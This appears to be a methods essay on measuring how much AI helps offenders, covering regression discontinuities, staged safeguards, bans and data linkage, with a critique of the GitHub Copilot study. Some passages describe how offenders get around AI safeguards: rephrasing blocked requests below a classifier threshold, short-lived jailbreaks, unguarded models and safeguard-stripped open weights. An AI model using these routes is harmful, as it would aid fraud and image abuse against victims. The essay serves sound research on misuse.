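*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2025), a summary for managers from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, calls the study one of the largest natural experiments on generative AI, with 187,489 developers. But the main estimates come from about 5,500 developers within 100 ranks of the cutoff. The researchers excluded anyone who had used Copilot during its earlier free preview.

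| First year after launch | Just outside the programme | Change from eligibility |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who ever used Copilot | 10.0% | +6.1 points |
| Days of Copilot use | 2.1 | +6.9 |
| Coding, as a share of public activity | 43.4% | +5.4 points |
| Project management, as a share of public activity | 40.2% | −10.0 points |

Coding here includes uploading code and starting projects, while project management includes sorting bug reports and reviewing other people's code. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that developers with Copilot could solve more problems without help from others. The coding share rose by 11.2 points among developers with newer accounts, compared with 2.5 points among those with older accounts.

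During the study's main period, Copilot used a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 series to complete lines of code, and had no chat feature. The estimates are therefore a poor guide to the effects of coding agents, which can write and test whole programs. The researchers also saw only public projects, although 45.5% of Copilot use came in weeks when the developer did no public work.

### Checks on the Copilot estimates

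If developers had been able to game the ranking, unusually many would have ended up just inside the programme. Justin McCrary's 2008 test checks for this by looking for a jump in the number of people at the cutoff. Hoffmann and colleagues found 478 fewer weekly records per rank on the eligible side, with a standard error of 417, whereas gaming would have produced more. But there were only about 1,100 records per rank on average, so the test could have missed quite a large imbalance, and the secrecy of the ranking is better evidence against gaming.

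The researchers also found no significant jump in developers' followers, achievements, account age or share of their projects' code. In GitHub's interview *Inside the research*, one of them says the team can be certain that access to Copilot alone drove the changes.

That is too confident, because the effects are too large for the number of people who started using Copilot. Eligibility raised use by 6.1 percentage points and lowered the project management share by 10.0. If the whole change came from those extra users, their share would have to have fallen by 10.0 ÷ 0.061, or about 164 points, which is impossible. The same calculation for coding gives a rise of 88 points, which is also impossible for anyone who already spent 43% of their activity on coding.

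The jump in use has a standard error of 2.3 points. Even at the top of its 95% interval, about 10.7 points, the extra users would have had to switch from doing almost nothing but project management to doing almost none. The data also omit Copilot licences paid for by employers, but this would matter only if eligible developers were more likely than ineligible ones to have them. Spillovers might explain part of the gap, since a maintainer with Copilot could fix bugs that colleagues would otherwise have had to manage.

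A more likely explanation is that developers on the two sides of the cutoff already worked differently. Starring, which is a way of bookmarking a project, made up 3.5% of activity just outside the programme and 8.0% just inside it. Code completion has no obvious connection with bookmarking, so this result resembles a failed negative-control test. The main estimates also shrink under other methods:

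| Change in share of public activity, in points | Coding | Project management |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, 100 ranks either side | +5.4 | −10.0 |
| Narrowest bandwidth, 35 to 38 ranks either side | +2.3 | −5.1 |
| Change from the year before launch, April 2025 version | +3.2 | −3.3 |
| Change from the year before launch, October 2024 version | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The last two rows compare eligible and ineligible developers before and after the launch, which removes any lasting difference between them. The October 2024 version of Hoffmann and colleagues' paper reported the smallest estimates, and the April 2025 version replaced them with larger ones from a bigger sample. If eligibility raised use by the same 6.1 points in the October sample, only the October estimates imply believable effects on the extra users: about 7 points more coding and 18 points less project management.

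The reported standard errors of about 0.2 points are also too small. They match the formula above only if the 269,546 weekly records are independent observations, but the outcome is a running total of each developer's activity, which changes little from week to week. Treating the 5,500 developers as the observations gives a standard error of about 1.2 points for coding. The main estimate would still be statistically significant, but the estimate from the narrowest bandwidth would not.

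Free access to Copilot may well have shifted some work from project management to coding, but any shift was probably much smaller than the headline figures.

### Manipulation, other benefits and distance from the cutoff

Manipulation is a greater danger when people know the cutoff. *Donor's Deferral and Return Behavior* (2019) studies blood donors whose haemoglobin must exceed a minimum. Medical staff sometimes raised the recorded level above the cutoff so that people could donate. Donors just above the cutoff therefore included some whom staff had chosen to help. To account for this, the study calculates a range of possible effects.

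The same method applies to the bank. Suppose that 100 staff score just below 70 and 125 just above, and that managers raised the marks of the extra 25. Of the 125, 75 (60%) meet their sales target, compared with 45% of those just below. If all 25 met the target, 50% of the other 100 did; if none of the 25 did, 75% of the others did. The effect on people whose marks were genuine is therefore between 5 and 30 percentage points.

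Other benefits may start at the same cutoff. If the bank also promotes everyone who scores at least 70, the jump in sales combines the effects of the promotion and the assistant. Analysts can sometimes separate the two effects with a difference in discontinuities, which subtracts the jump at the cutoff in a period when only the other benefit existed. *Correcting invalid regression discontinuity designs with multiple time period data* (2024) develops this approach and applies it to the debts of Italian municipalities.

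*Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026) uses a regression discontinuity design in schools. In the autumn, pupils had only AI tutoring. In the spring, human tutors joined, taking a proactive role with pupils on one side of the median prior score and a reactive role with those on the other. Subtracting the autumn jump in outcomes at the median from the spring jump removes any difference that existed before the human tutors joined. The result is the effect of proactive rather than reactive human tutoring, not the effect of the AI tutoring.

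Even a sound estimate applies only near the cutoff. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that eligible developers tried programming languages associated with salaries $1,683 a year higher. They subtracted the $120 cost of Copilot and multiplied the rest by 300,000 maintainers to get about $468 million a year. This calculation, which they call back-of-the-envelope, assumes that the most prominent maintainers, hundreds of ranks from the cutoff, would respond like those beside it.

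The jump also misses any effect that the rule has on people on both sides of the threshold. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) points out that a threshold can change behaviour even if the reward does little. Staff who study hard to reach 70 may sell more whether or not they pass, and comparing 69 with 70 would not capture that gain. The paper addresses this by comparing people who face different thresholds, as successive cohorts did in Colombia's Ser Pilo Paga student financial aid programme.

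### A release date as the cutoff

Some analysts treat time as the running variable and a release date as the cutoff. This resembles a regression discontinuity but is closer to an event study, as Hausman and Rapson (2017) explain in *Regression Discontinuity in Time*. In the ordinary design, a larger sample puts more people near the cutoff. If everyone gets access on the same day, the number of days near that date is fixed, so analysts who want more data have to use months further away, when other things were changing. Luu and Samuel's interrupted time series of cybercrime reports, for example, used nearly a year of data on each side of ChatGPT's release.

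Outcomes on neighbouring days also tend to be similar, so a few bad weeks just after a release can look like a jump. Testing for manipulation does not help, because the calendar has the same number of days whatever people do. Users can still postpone projects until a new model comes out, which would make the weeks before the release unusually quiet.

Regression discontinuity measures an immediate change, but AI adoption tends to be gradual. If a chatbot would eventually raise scam volumes by 20%, and 5% of its eventual users join in the first week, the jump at release would be about 1%.

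### Spending tiers

AI companies often give customers higher limits or earlier access once they have spent a certain amount. In September 2024, for example, OpenAI first offered its o1-preview model in its API only to customers in the highest usage tier, who had paid at least $1,000. An analyst could compare the later output of customers who had spent $990 with that of customers who had spent $1,010.

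Customers can see the tiers and choose what they spend, so this is probably the weakest of the cutoffs that AI companies create. A developer who expects to need the model next month can prepay to reach $1,000. The customers just above the line would include many with big plans, who would have produced more anyway. There should also be unusually many customers at exactly $1,000.

A surprise change in the rule would be more useful. If a company announced without warning that everyone who had already spent $700 would get a new model, customers could not have adjusted their earlier spending to qualify. Analysts would have to use spending up to the day of the announcement as the running variable, because customers could respond afterwards.

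### Turning 18

Several chatbot companies restrict what minors can do. In November 2025, Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, barred under-18s from open-ended conversations. OpenAI has been building a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. With dates of birth from official records, analysts could test whether fraud losses, school results or mental health change abruptly at 18.

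Teenagers can't change their birthdays, but they can lie about them to a company. If most 17-year-olds who want the adult version already have it, turning 18 barely changes use, and the fuzzy estimate, which divides by that change, will magnify any small bias. If the company estimates age from behaviour, access depends on that estimate and may change months before or after the birthday. The estimate would then be a better running variable than actual age, although teenagers could influence it by writing like adults.

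The other changes at 18 are a more serious problem. In many countries, people can vote, borrow money, buy alcohol and gamble once they turn 18, and courts treat them as adults. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 people just under 18 lose money to fraud each month, compared with 16 in every 1,000 just over 18. If the jump was 4 per 1,000 in 2021, before ChatGPT, the difference-in-discontinuities estimate of the effect of chatbot access is only 2 per 1,000. This assumes the other effects of turning 18 stayed the same, which would be wrong if, say, online betting had grown since 2021.

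The estimate would also cover only the first weeks or months of adult access. It would help in deciding whether to set the age limit at 18, but it would be of little use for estimating uplift among older offenders, who may commit far more of the fraud.

### Risk scores

Some providers run classifiers that score conversations or accounts for signs of misuse, and block a reply or send an account for review when the score passes a threshold. An analyst could compare the number of frauds later linked to accounts just above and just below the threshold. If a score of 0.90 leads to a ban and 0.89 doesn't, the difference in later fraud is the effect of losing the service.

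This cutoff shares the main advantage of GitHub's ranking, because users normally see neither the score nor the threshold. The company also records both exactly. But a persistent offender can rephrase a blocked request until it goes through, so successful attempts would pile up just below the threshold. Using only each account's first score would avoid much of this problem.

Banks and other outside organisations hold most of the outcome data, so the provider would have to link their records to accounts on both sides of the threshold. The provider's own logs can't replace those records, because a banned account stops sending suspicious requests even if its owner has moved to a rival provider.

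Reviewers may report an account to the police as well as ban it, and the jump at the threshold would then combine the two effects. If reviewers ban only some of the accounts they see, the design is fuzzy, and any effect of the review other than through the ban violates the exclusion restriction.

Detecting effects on rare outcomes would require very large samples. If 2% of accounts just below the threshold later appear in a fraud report, and a ban would cut this to 1.5%, then by the formula above an analyst would need about 100,000 accounts near the threshold to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

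The accounts near the threshold are ambiguous. People who make openly criminal requests score far above it, so analysts can't use this design to estimate how much AI would have helped them. If the company moved the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80, analysts could estimate the effect at a second point, and could compare accounts that scored 0.85 before the change with those that scored 0.85 after it. Neither estimate would cover the highest scores, because no company is likely to leave those accounts alone just to allow a comparison.

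## Designing an observational study of misuse uplift

AI companies keep changing who can use their systems and what the systems will do, and researchers may be able to use each change to estimate how much AI helps offenders. Whether they can depends first on how often the harm occurs.

### How many incidents a study needs

Suppose police record 200 incidents of some crime in the year before a model's release and 220 in the year after. If incidents happen independently, the standard error of a count is roughly its square root, and the standard error of the difference is √(200 + 220), or about 20. The rise of 20 is about one standard error, and chance alone would produce a change at least that large about a third of the time.

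To have an 80% chance of detecting a real proportional rise r at the 5% significance level, a study needs roughly this many incidents in the earlier period:

Incidents needed = 7.84 × (2 + r) ÷ r²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

| Real rise in incidents | Incidents needed in the earlier period |
|---|---|
| 2% | 39,600 |
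| 10% | 1,650 |
| 50% | 80 |
| 100% | 24 |

These figures are minimums. One gang's campaign can produce hundreds of complaints in a week, and if such clustering makes the variance ten times the count, the study needs ten times as many incidents. A comparison group of similar size roughly doubles the requirement, because its counts also vary by chance.

Scams and spam are common enough that random noise hardly matters, and confounding becomes the main problem. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) cites American figures of more than 1.15 million identity-theft cases, and Luu and Samuel's data on crypto scams would supply 1,650 reports in about two weeks. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of scam texts that people posted on Reddit, found a sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 in scams that ask the target to reply. ChatGPT and cheap phishing kits both arrived in that period,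 and collecting more texts would not separate their effects.

Image abuse is also frequent enough to study. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) sampled public conversations with Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, from 19 February to 27 March 2026. Of about 50,000 conversations in which Grok made an image, roughly 3% produced a sexualised picture of a real person without consent, or about 1,500 cases in 37 days. At that rate, a study would need about six weeks of sampling before a change in Grok's safeguards and six weeks after it to detect a 10% difference. The sampling began two months after Grok gained image editing, so the 3% figure measures how common the abuse was, not how much the feature added to it.

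Mass-casualty attacks are too rare for a before-and-after comparison. If one happened every ten years and AI doubled the rate, the earlier period would have to last about 240 years to contain the 24 attacks needed to detect the change. An absence of attacks is also weak evidence that AI has not raised the rate. When no attacks happen for n years, the 95% upper limit on the yearly rate is about 3 ÷ n, so four years without an attack after a model's release are compatible with 0.75 attacks a year, more than seven times the assumed baseline of 0.1. For these harms, companies have to rely on trials and on expert judgement about each step of an attack.

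Adding near-misses would raise the count but mix different kinds of events. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a yearly index of AI incidents that combines actual harms, misuse that companies stopped, and lawsuits. It warns that the index's three annual figures cannot establish a trend.

### Adoption, attempts and success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits the number of attempts, one of the factors in total harm, into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year. It calls the proportional rise in the chance of success "efficacy uplift" and the rise in the total number of attempts "volume uplift". Since only some offenders use AI, a study of deployment also has to measure adoption.

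Take 1,000 offenders who each make 10 attempts a year, of which 1% succeed. If 30% of them adopt AI, and adopters then make 15 attempts each and succeed 2% of the time, the totals are:

| | Offenders | Attempts each | Success rate | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 100 |
| With AI: non-adopters | 700 | 10 | 1% | 70 |
| With AI: adopters | 300 | 15 | 2% | 90 |

Incidents rise from 100 to 160. A trial that measured only success rates would correctly find that AI doubles them, but applying that result to the adopters' original 3,000 attempts would predict only 30 of the 60 extra incidents. The other 30 come from the 1,500 additional attempts. Of these, 15 would have happened even at the old success rate, and 15 happen only because AI raises both the number of attempts and the success rate.

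Population averages can greatly understate the rise in incidents if adopters were already more successful than non-adopters. Suppose the 300 adopters succeeded 2% of the time without AI, while the other 700 succeeded about 0.57% of the time. The baseline is still 100 incidents. If AI again raises adopters' attempts by half and doubles their success rate, incidents rise by 120 instead of 60. A study therefore needs adopters' own earlier records.

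The example also assumes that the number of offenders stays at 1,000. Research by Socure, an identity-verification company, suggests that AI is drawing new people into consumer fraud, as reported in *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones* (Singal, 2026). Socure sells defences against such fraud, so its evidence deserves some caution. If 100 newcomers performed like the adopters, they would add another 30 incidents, which a study that followed only known offenders would miss.

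Evidence on attempts is the scarcest. Attackers rarely publish anything about their campaigns, and Murray and colleagues found that their nine cybersecurity experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers and attempts than about success rates. Some of that difference arises because success rates can't exceed 100%, while counts have no such limit.

Adoption is easier to observe, at least in part. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) examined 97,895 threads started on cybercrime forums between November 2022 and December 2025. Coding assistants mostly helped people who could already program, while novices got more from ready-made scripts. AI had a larger effect on spam, social media bots and some romance scams. When the researchers extended the data to July 2026, they found that forum members had begun using Claude for coding in large numbers from January.

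Forum threads show what people choose to discuss, and successful or professional criminals may keep quiet. Automated labelling of the threads also added errors. A language model classed 106 threads as accounts of someone using AI to overcome a barrier, but when the researchers read them, they found its specific labels almost always wrong. Simply counting the labels would have given a poor measure of adoption.

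### Staged safeguards

An estimand for misuse has to specify which offenders it covers, because a teenager with one free account and a gang with fifty would respond very differently to the same restriction. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing offenders by six attributes, including technical skill, money and available time, before any evaluation begins.

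When a provider tightens a safeguard for some accounts before others, analysts can compare the frauds later linked to the two groups. The estimand is the effect of the tighter safeguard on offenders who use that provider, given the alternatives available to them. In the worked example, AI adds 60 incidents. If every adopter met the new safeguard and switched to a rival model that gave 80% of the same benefit, the safeguard would prevent only 12. That figure would be right for judging the safeguard but would understate the uplift over having no AI by a factor of five.

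The quality of the substitutes changes over time, so it has to be measured. Hughes and colleagues found that after late 2024, forum users struggled to get around the safeguards on mainstream chatbots, and that the methods they shared usually stopped working within days. Many turned to models they could run on their own computers, which were slower and much less capable. According to the security company ThreatDown, by July 2026 the sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,000 models advertised as having no guardrails. That count shows that substitutes are easy to find, but it doesn't measure how well they work.

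Offenders can also switch from an account with the tighter safeguard to one without it at the same provider. This would shift frauds from one group to the other and make the safeguard look more effective than it was. Staging the change by country or payment method would make such moves harder, and counting all frauds in each area, not just those linked to the provider's accounts, would show whether the total fell. The provider should also randomize the order of the rollout, because it would otherwise be tempted to start with the accounts that worry it most.

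The same check applies to smaller changes. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) studied Reddit posts about apps that turn ordinary photographs into nudes, and found that mentions of one app dwindled after its terms of service changed in October 2025. Users may have given up or moved to another app, so a study should track total mentions across all the apps.

### Account bans and site shutdowns

The estimand for a ban is its effect on later offending by the people banned. Providers ban accounts when suspicious activity peaks, so offending would often have fallen afterwards even without the ban, and a before-and-after comparison would tend to overstate the effect. A better comparison is with accounts the provider had also flagged but not yet reviewed, if the order of review was close to random.

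The design is most likely to fail because banned users adapt. Hughes and colleagues describe an active trade in resold chatbot accounts and services for evading bans, so a banned scammer may be back within hours under another name. Analysts can check for this by tracing identifiers from outside the platform, such as the phone numbers and cryptocurrency addresses that victims report, instead of accounts. They should also estimate the effect week by week, because an early drop may not last.

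The market for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it fails, can recover quickly after police act against the websites that sell them. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) found only a temporary reduction in attack traffic after the FBI took down 15 such sites in December 2018. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) studied a larger operation that began in December 2022. Its first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20–40% and its second had little effect. The overall effect lasted about six weeks at most, so researchers who stopped measuring after a month would have judged the operation a success. Sites that reappeared under new addresses had lost 80–90% of their visitors, so customers probably went to other sellers.

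Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for this kind of displacement after MrDeepfakes, a large site for fake pornography of real people, shut down on 5 May 2025. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes publishing such images a federal crime. They treated the two events as a single shock and measured activity at three other sites.

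The study used a synthetic control, which combines several imperfect comparison groups into one. For each site, the researchers weighted the forums for other kinds of pornography so that their average weekly posts best matched those of the deepfake forum before the events. The estimated effect is the gap between the deepfake forum and this average afterwards. At one unnamed site, the deepfake forum gained 737 posts a week.

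To judge whether chance could explain the gap, the analysis was repeated as if each of the other forums had been the affected one. The deepfake forum diverged most of the 27 forums, which gives p = 1/27, or 0.037. On the message board 4chan, the affected forum also diverged most, but out of only 10, so p could not have been lower than 0.10. The lowest possible p depends on the number of forums compared, so millions of extra posts would not reduce it.

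Migration alone probably doesn't explain the whole gain at the unnamed site. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over seven years, or about 130 a week, so its users would have had to post far more after moving. The deepfake forum's unusual growth had also begun in mid-March, before either event. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users anticipated the law or reacted to a British deadline under the Online Safety Act. Improving image generators could also have made AI forums grow faster than the others, and a synthetic control estimate would include that growth in the effect of the shutdown. The study is good evidence that closing one site did not suppress deepfakes elsewhere, but weaker evidence that the closure caused the whole increase.

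### Country availability and model retirements

When a provider opens or closes its service in one country, the estimand is the effect of availability on offences committed by people there. But police statistics usually record offences by where the victim lives, and a scammer may defraud people in many other countries. The effect would then be spread thinly across other countries' figures, including those of the comparison group.

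Image abuse suits this design better than investment fraud. On 4chan, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that people asking for fake nudes often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates, who mostly live in the same country as the person asking. As a check, analysts can estimate the effect separately for harms between people who know each other and for online fraud by strangers. If availability matters, the effect should be larger for the first group. Analysts also need evidence that availability changed offenders' use of AI, since many offenders already hide their location.

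Studying a model's retirement estimates a narrower effect, the uplift of the old model over its successor, because users usually move to the successor. This uplift may be negative if the new model is more capable. The successor may also refuse more requests, in which case the estimate combines a change in ability with a change in safeguards. Providers normally announce retirements in advance, so offenders can prepare, and analysts should look for changes from the day of the announcement.

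Model retirements could still help estimate uplift among customers of criminal AI services. ThreatDown traced some of the most active malicious AI tools and found that they rent their models from mainstream providers. If several criminal services depended on one model, withdrawing it would disrupt them all at once, and researchers could track their customers' offences. This design would also be weaker if sellers could switch to another company's model in an afternoon, so the first step is to check whether the services actually went down.

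### Open weights and vetted access

An open-weight release lets anyone download a model and run it unmonitored, so the estimand is the effect of permanent, unmonitored access compared with the hosted and open models that people already had. As with the NovelAI leak, nobody can later withdraw the model to test the result, and other releases follow within weeks. Everyone gets access at once, as with ChatGPT, so analysts have to compare harms that are more and less exposed to the model and check that their trends were parallel before the release.

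In a study of an open release, more than one date may matter. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a theoretical model of open releases, points out that skilled users can strip out a model's safeguards, but that the safeguards can still deter opportunists. Skilled offenders might therefore respond soon after the release, and less skilled ones only when somebody publishes a stripped version that needs no expertise. If low-skill offences rose at the second date but not at the first, that would suggest that even removable safeguards had been deterring people.

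Some providers reserve a powerful model for organisations they have vetted, as Anthropic has done with Mythos because of its hacking ability. Researchers could estimate the benefit to vetted users by comparing organisations admitted early with those admitted later. Spillovers are likely to make this benefit look too small, because an organisation that fixes a flaw in shared software also protects those still waiting for access. Researchers can check for this by comparing flaws in software that both groups use with flaws in systems that only one organisation runs. Most vetted users are defenders and very few offenders should get through the vetting, so this comparison can't directly estimate misuse uplift unless accounts leak.

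### Surrogate outcomes

Losses from fraud take months to appear, and many never do, so researchers often measure something earlier, such as clicks on a phishing link. This surrogate outcome predicts AI's effect on losses only if AI affects losses solely through clicks and a click leads to a loss as often with AI as without it.

Suppose scammers send 10,000 messages, 3% of recipients click, and 10% of those who click lose money. That makes 300 clicks and 30 victims. If AI doubles the clicks to 600, using clicks as a surrogate for losses gives an estimate of 60 victims. But the extra 300 people may be more sceptical than the first 300, and if only 2% of them lose money, the total is 36 victims, a rise of 20%. The error can also go the other way, since AI could make the later conversation more persuasive and raise losses without extra clicks.

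Clicks are only one of the stages an attack must get through. An analyst can test clicks as a surrogate for losses on past cases where banks know both, by checking whether the relationship between them is the same for AI-written and human-written messages.

Laboratory measures are further from real losses than clicks are. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tests whether a language model will run a delivery-fee scam, in which a seller takes money for shipping goods that never arrive. The same model plays both the scammer and the victim, so a payment shows that the model can persuade a copy of itself to pay. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) scores how useful a model's answers are for fraud, and found limited help when users did not try advanced ways around the safeguards. Neither test measures how many criminals would use the help, or how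 often.

Prices are a more promising surrogate. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what people charge for fake nudes as a measure of how well safeguards work. One seller in 2023 asked $1 a picture, or $40 for 50. If safeguards made the pictures harder to produce, the price should rise. But it would also rise if more people wanted them, so analysts need the quantity sold as well. A price increase suggests harder production if sales fall and greater demand if sales grow.

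### Reading a null result

A finding of no significant change is hard to interpret without knowing what size of change the study could have detected. With 200 incidents before and 200 after, the 95% interval for the change runs from about −20% to +20%. If 5% of offenders had adopted AI, and they had previously offended at the average rate, a 20% overall rise would mean that adopters were committing five times as many offences as before. The result would therefore be compatible with both no uplift and a fivefold increase among adopters.

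Better adoption data would narrow that range. If 50% of offenders had adopted AI, the same interval would rule out a rise of more than about 40% among the adopters. It helps to decide beforehand what size of uplift would justify action, then check whether the interval excludes it.

A precise null can still have several causes. Offenders may have switched to another model, in which case AI could provide a large uplift that no single provider's records would show. Defenders may have gained as much as attackers, which could keep total harm from rising even if AI helped criminals. The study period may also be too short for novices to learn. Researchers can check the method by running it on an event whose effect is already known. If it can't detect the 20–40% fall in denial-of-service attacks after the first wave of the operation that began in December 2022, its failure to find an effect of AI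 would be weak evidence that there is none.

### Linking the records

No single organisation holds adoption, attempts and losses. A full study would have to join at least these records:

| Holder | Records | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Sign-up dates, model and safeguard versions, refusals, flags, bans | Adoption and changes in access |
| Messaging and social media companies | Scam accounts, messages sent, removals | Attempts |
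| Banks and payment firms | Confirmed frauds, amounts, receiving accounts | Success and losses |
| Police and complaint centres | Dates, offence types, suspects' phone numbers and addresses | Success and links between cases |
| Researchers | Forum archives, victim surveys | Use of other models, unreported crime |

Phone numbers, email addresses and payment accounts can connect the rows, but offenders change them often. If matching succeeds for a random 20% of cases, the 100 incidents before AI and 160 after it become 20 and 32. The proportional rise is still 60%, but the difference of 12 is only 1.7 standard errors. Uneven matching is worse because it biases the estimate. If the provider began checking phone numbers during the study and the share of cases matched rose from 20% to 30%, the counts would be 20 and 48, and a rise of 60% would look like one of 140%.

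Most people in these records have done nothing wrong, and their conversations may cover their health, work or relationships. The matching seldom needs the text of conversations, so a trusted third party could compare coded identifiers and return only totals for each group. Ordinary hashing turns a phone number into a scrambled code, but anyone can hash every possible number and look up the matches, so the third party would need a secret key. Privacy rules that suppress small totals would also remove from the results the rare harms that are already hardest to study.

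Criminologists already share sensitive data under restrictions. The University of Cambridge licenses its forum archive to academic institutions for suitable projects. Hughes and colleagues altered their quotations and processed the posts on their own machines. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro published their data without naming two of the sites, and they check the identity and purpose of researchers who ask for the names. Neither dataset contains an AI provider's account records or banks' losses.

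The European Union's Digital Services Act could give researchers access to the provider's data. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which obliges OpenAI to give approved researchers access to data (Vermeulen and Lemoine, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The first such requests to any large platform are recent, and the Commission met with the companies in May to help launch them (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026).

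The scheme has limits for studying misuse. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, notes that the designation covers ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its conversational side. A researcher might therefore learn how people use its search function but not how scammers use it to write messages. Access is also subject to safeguards for proportionality, confidentiality and trade secrets, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. Researchers would still need separate agreements with banks and police to find out which users' activity ended in a loss.
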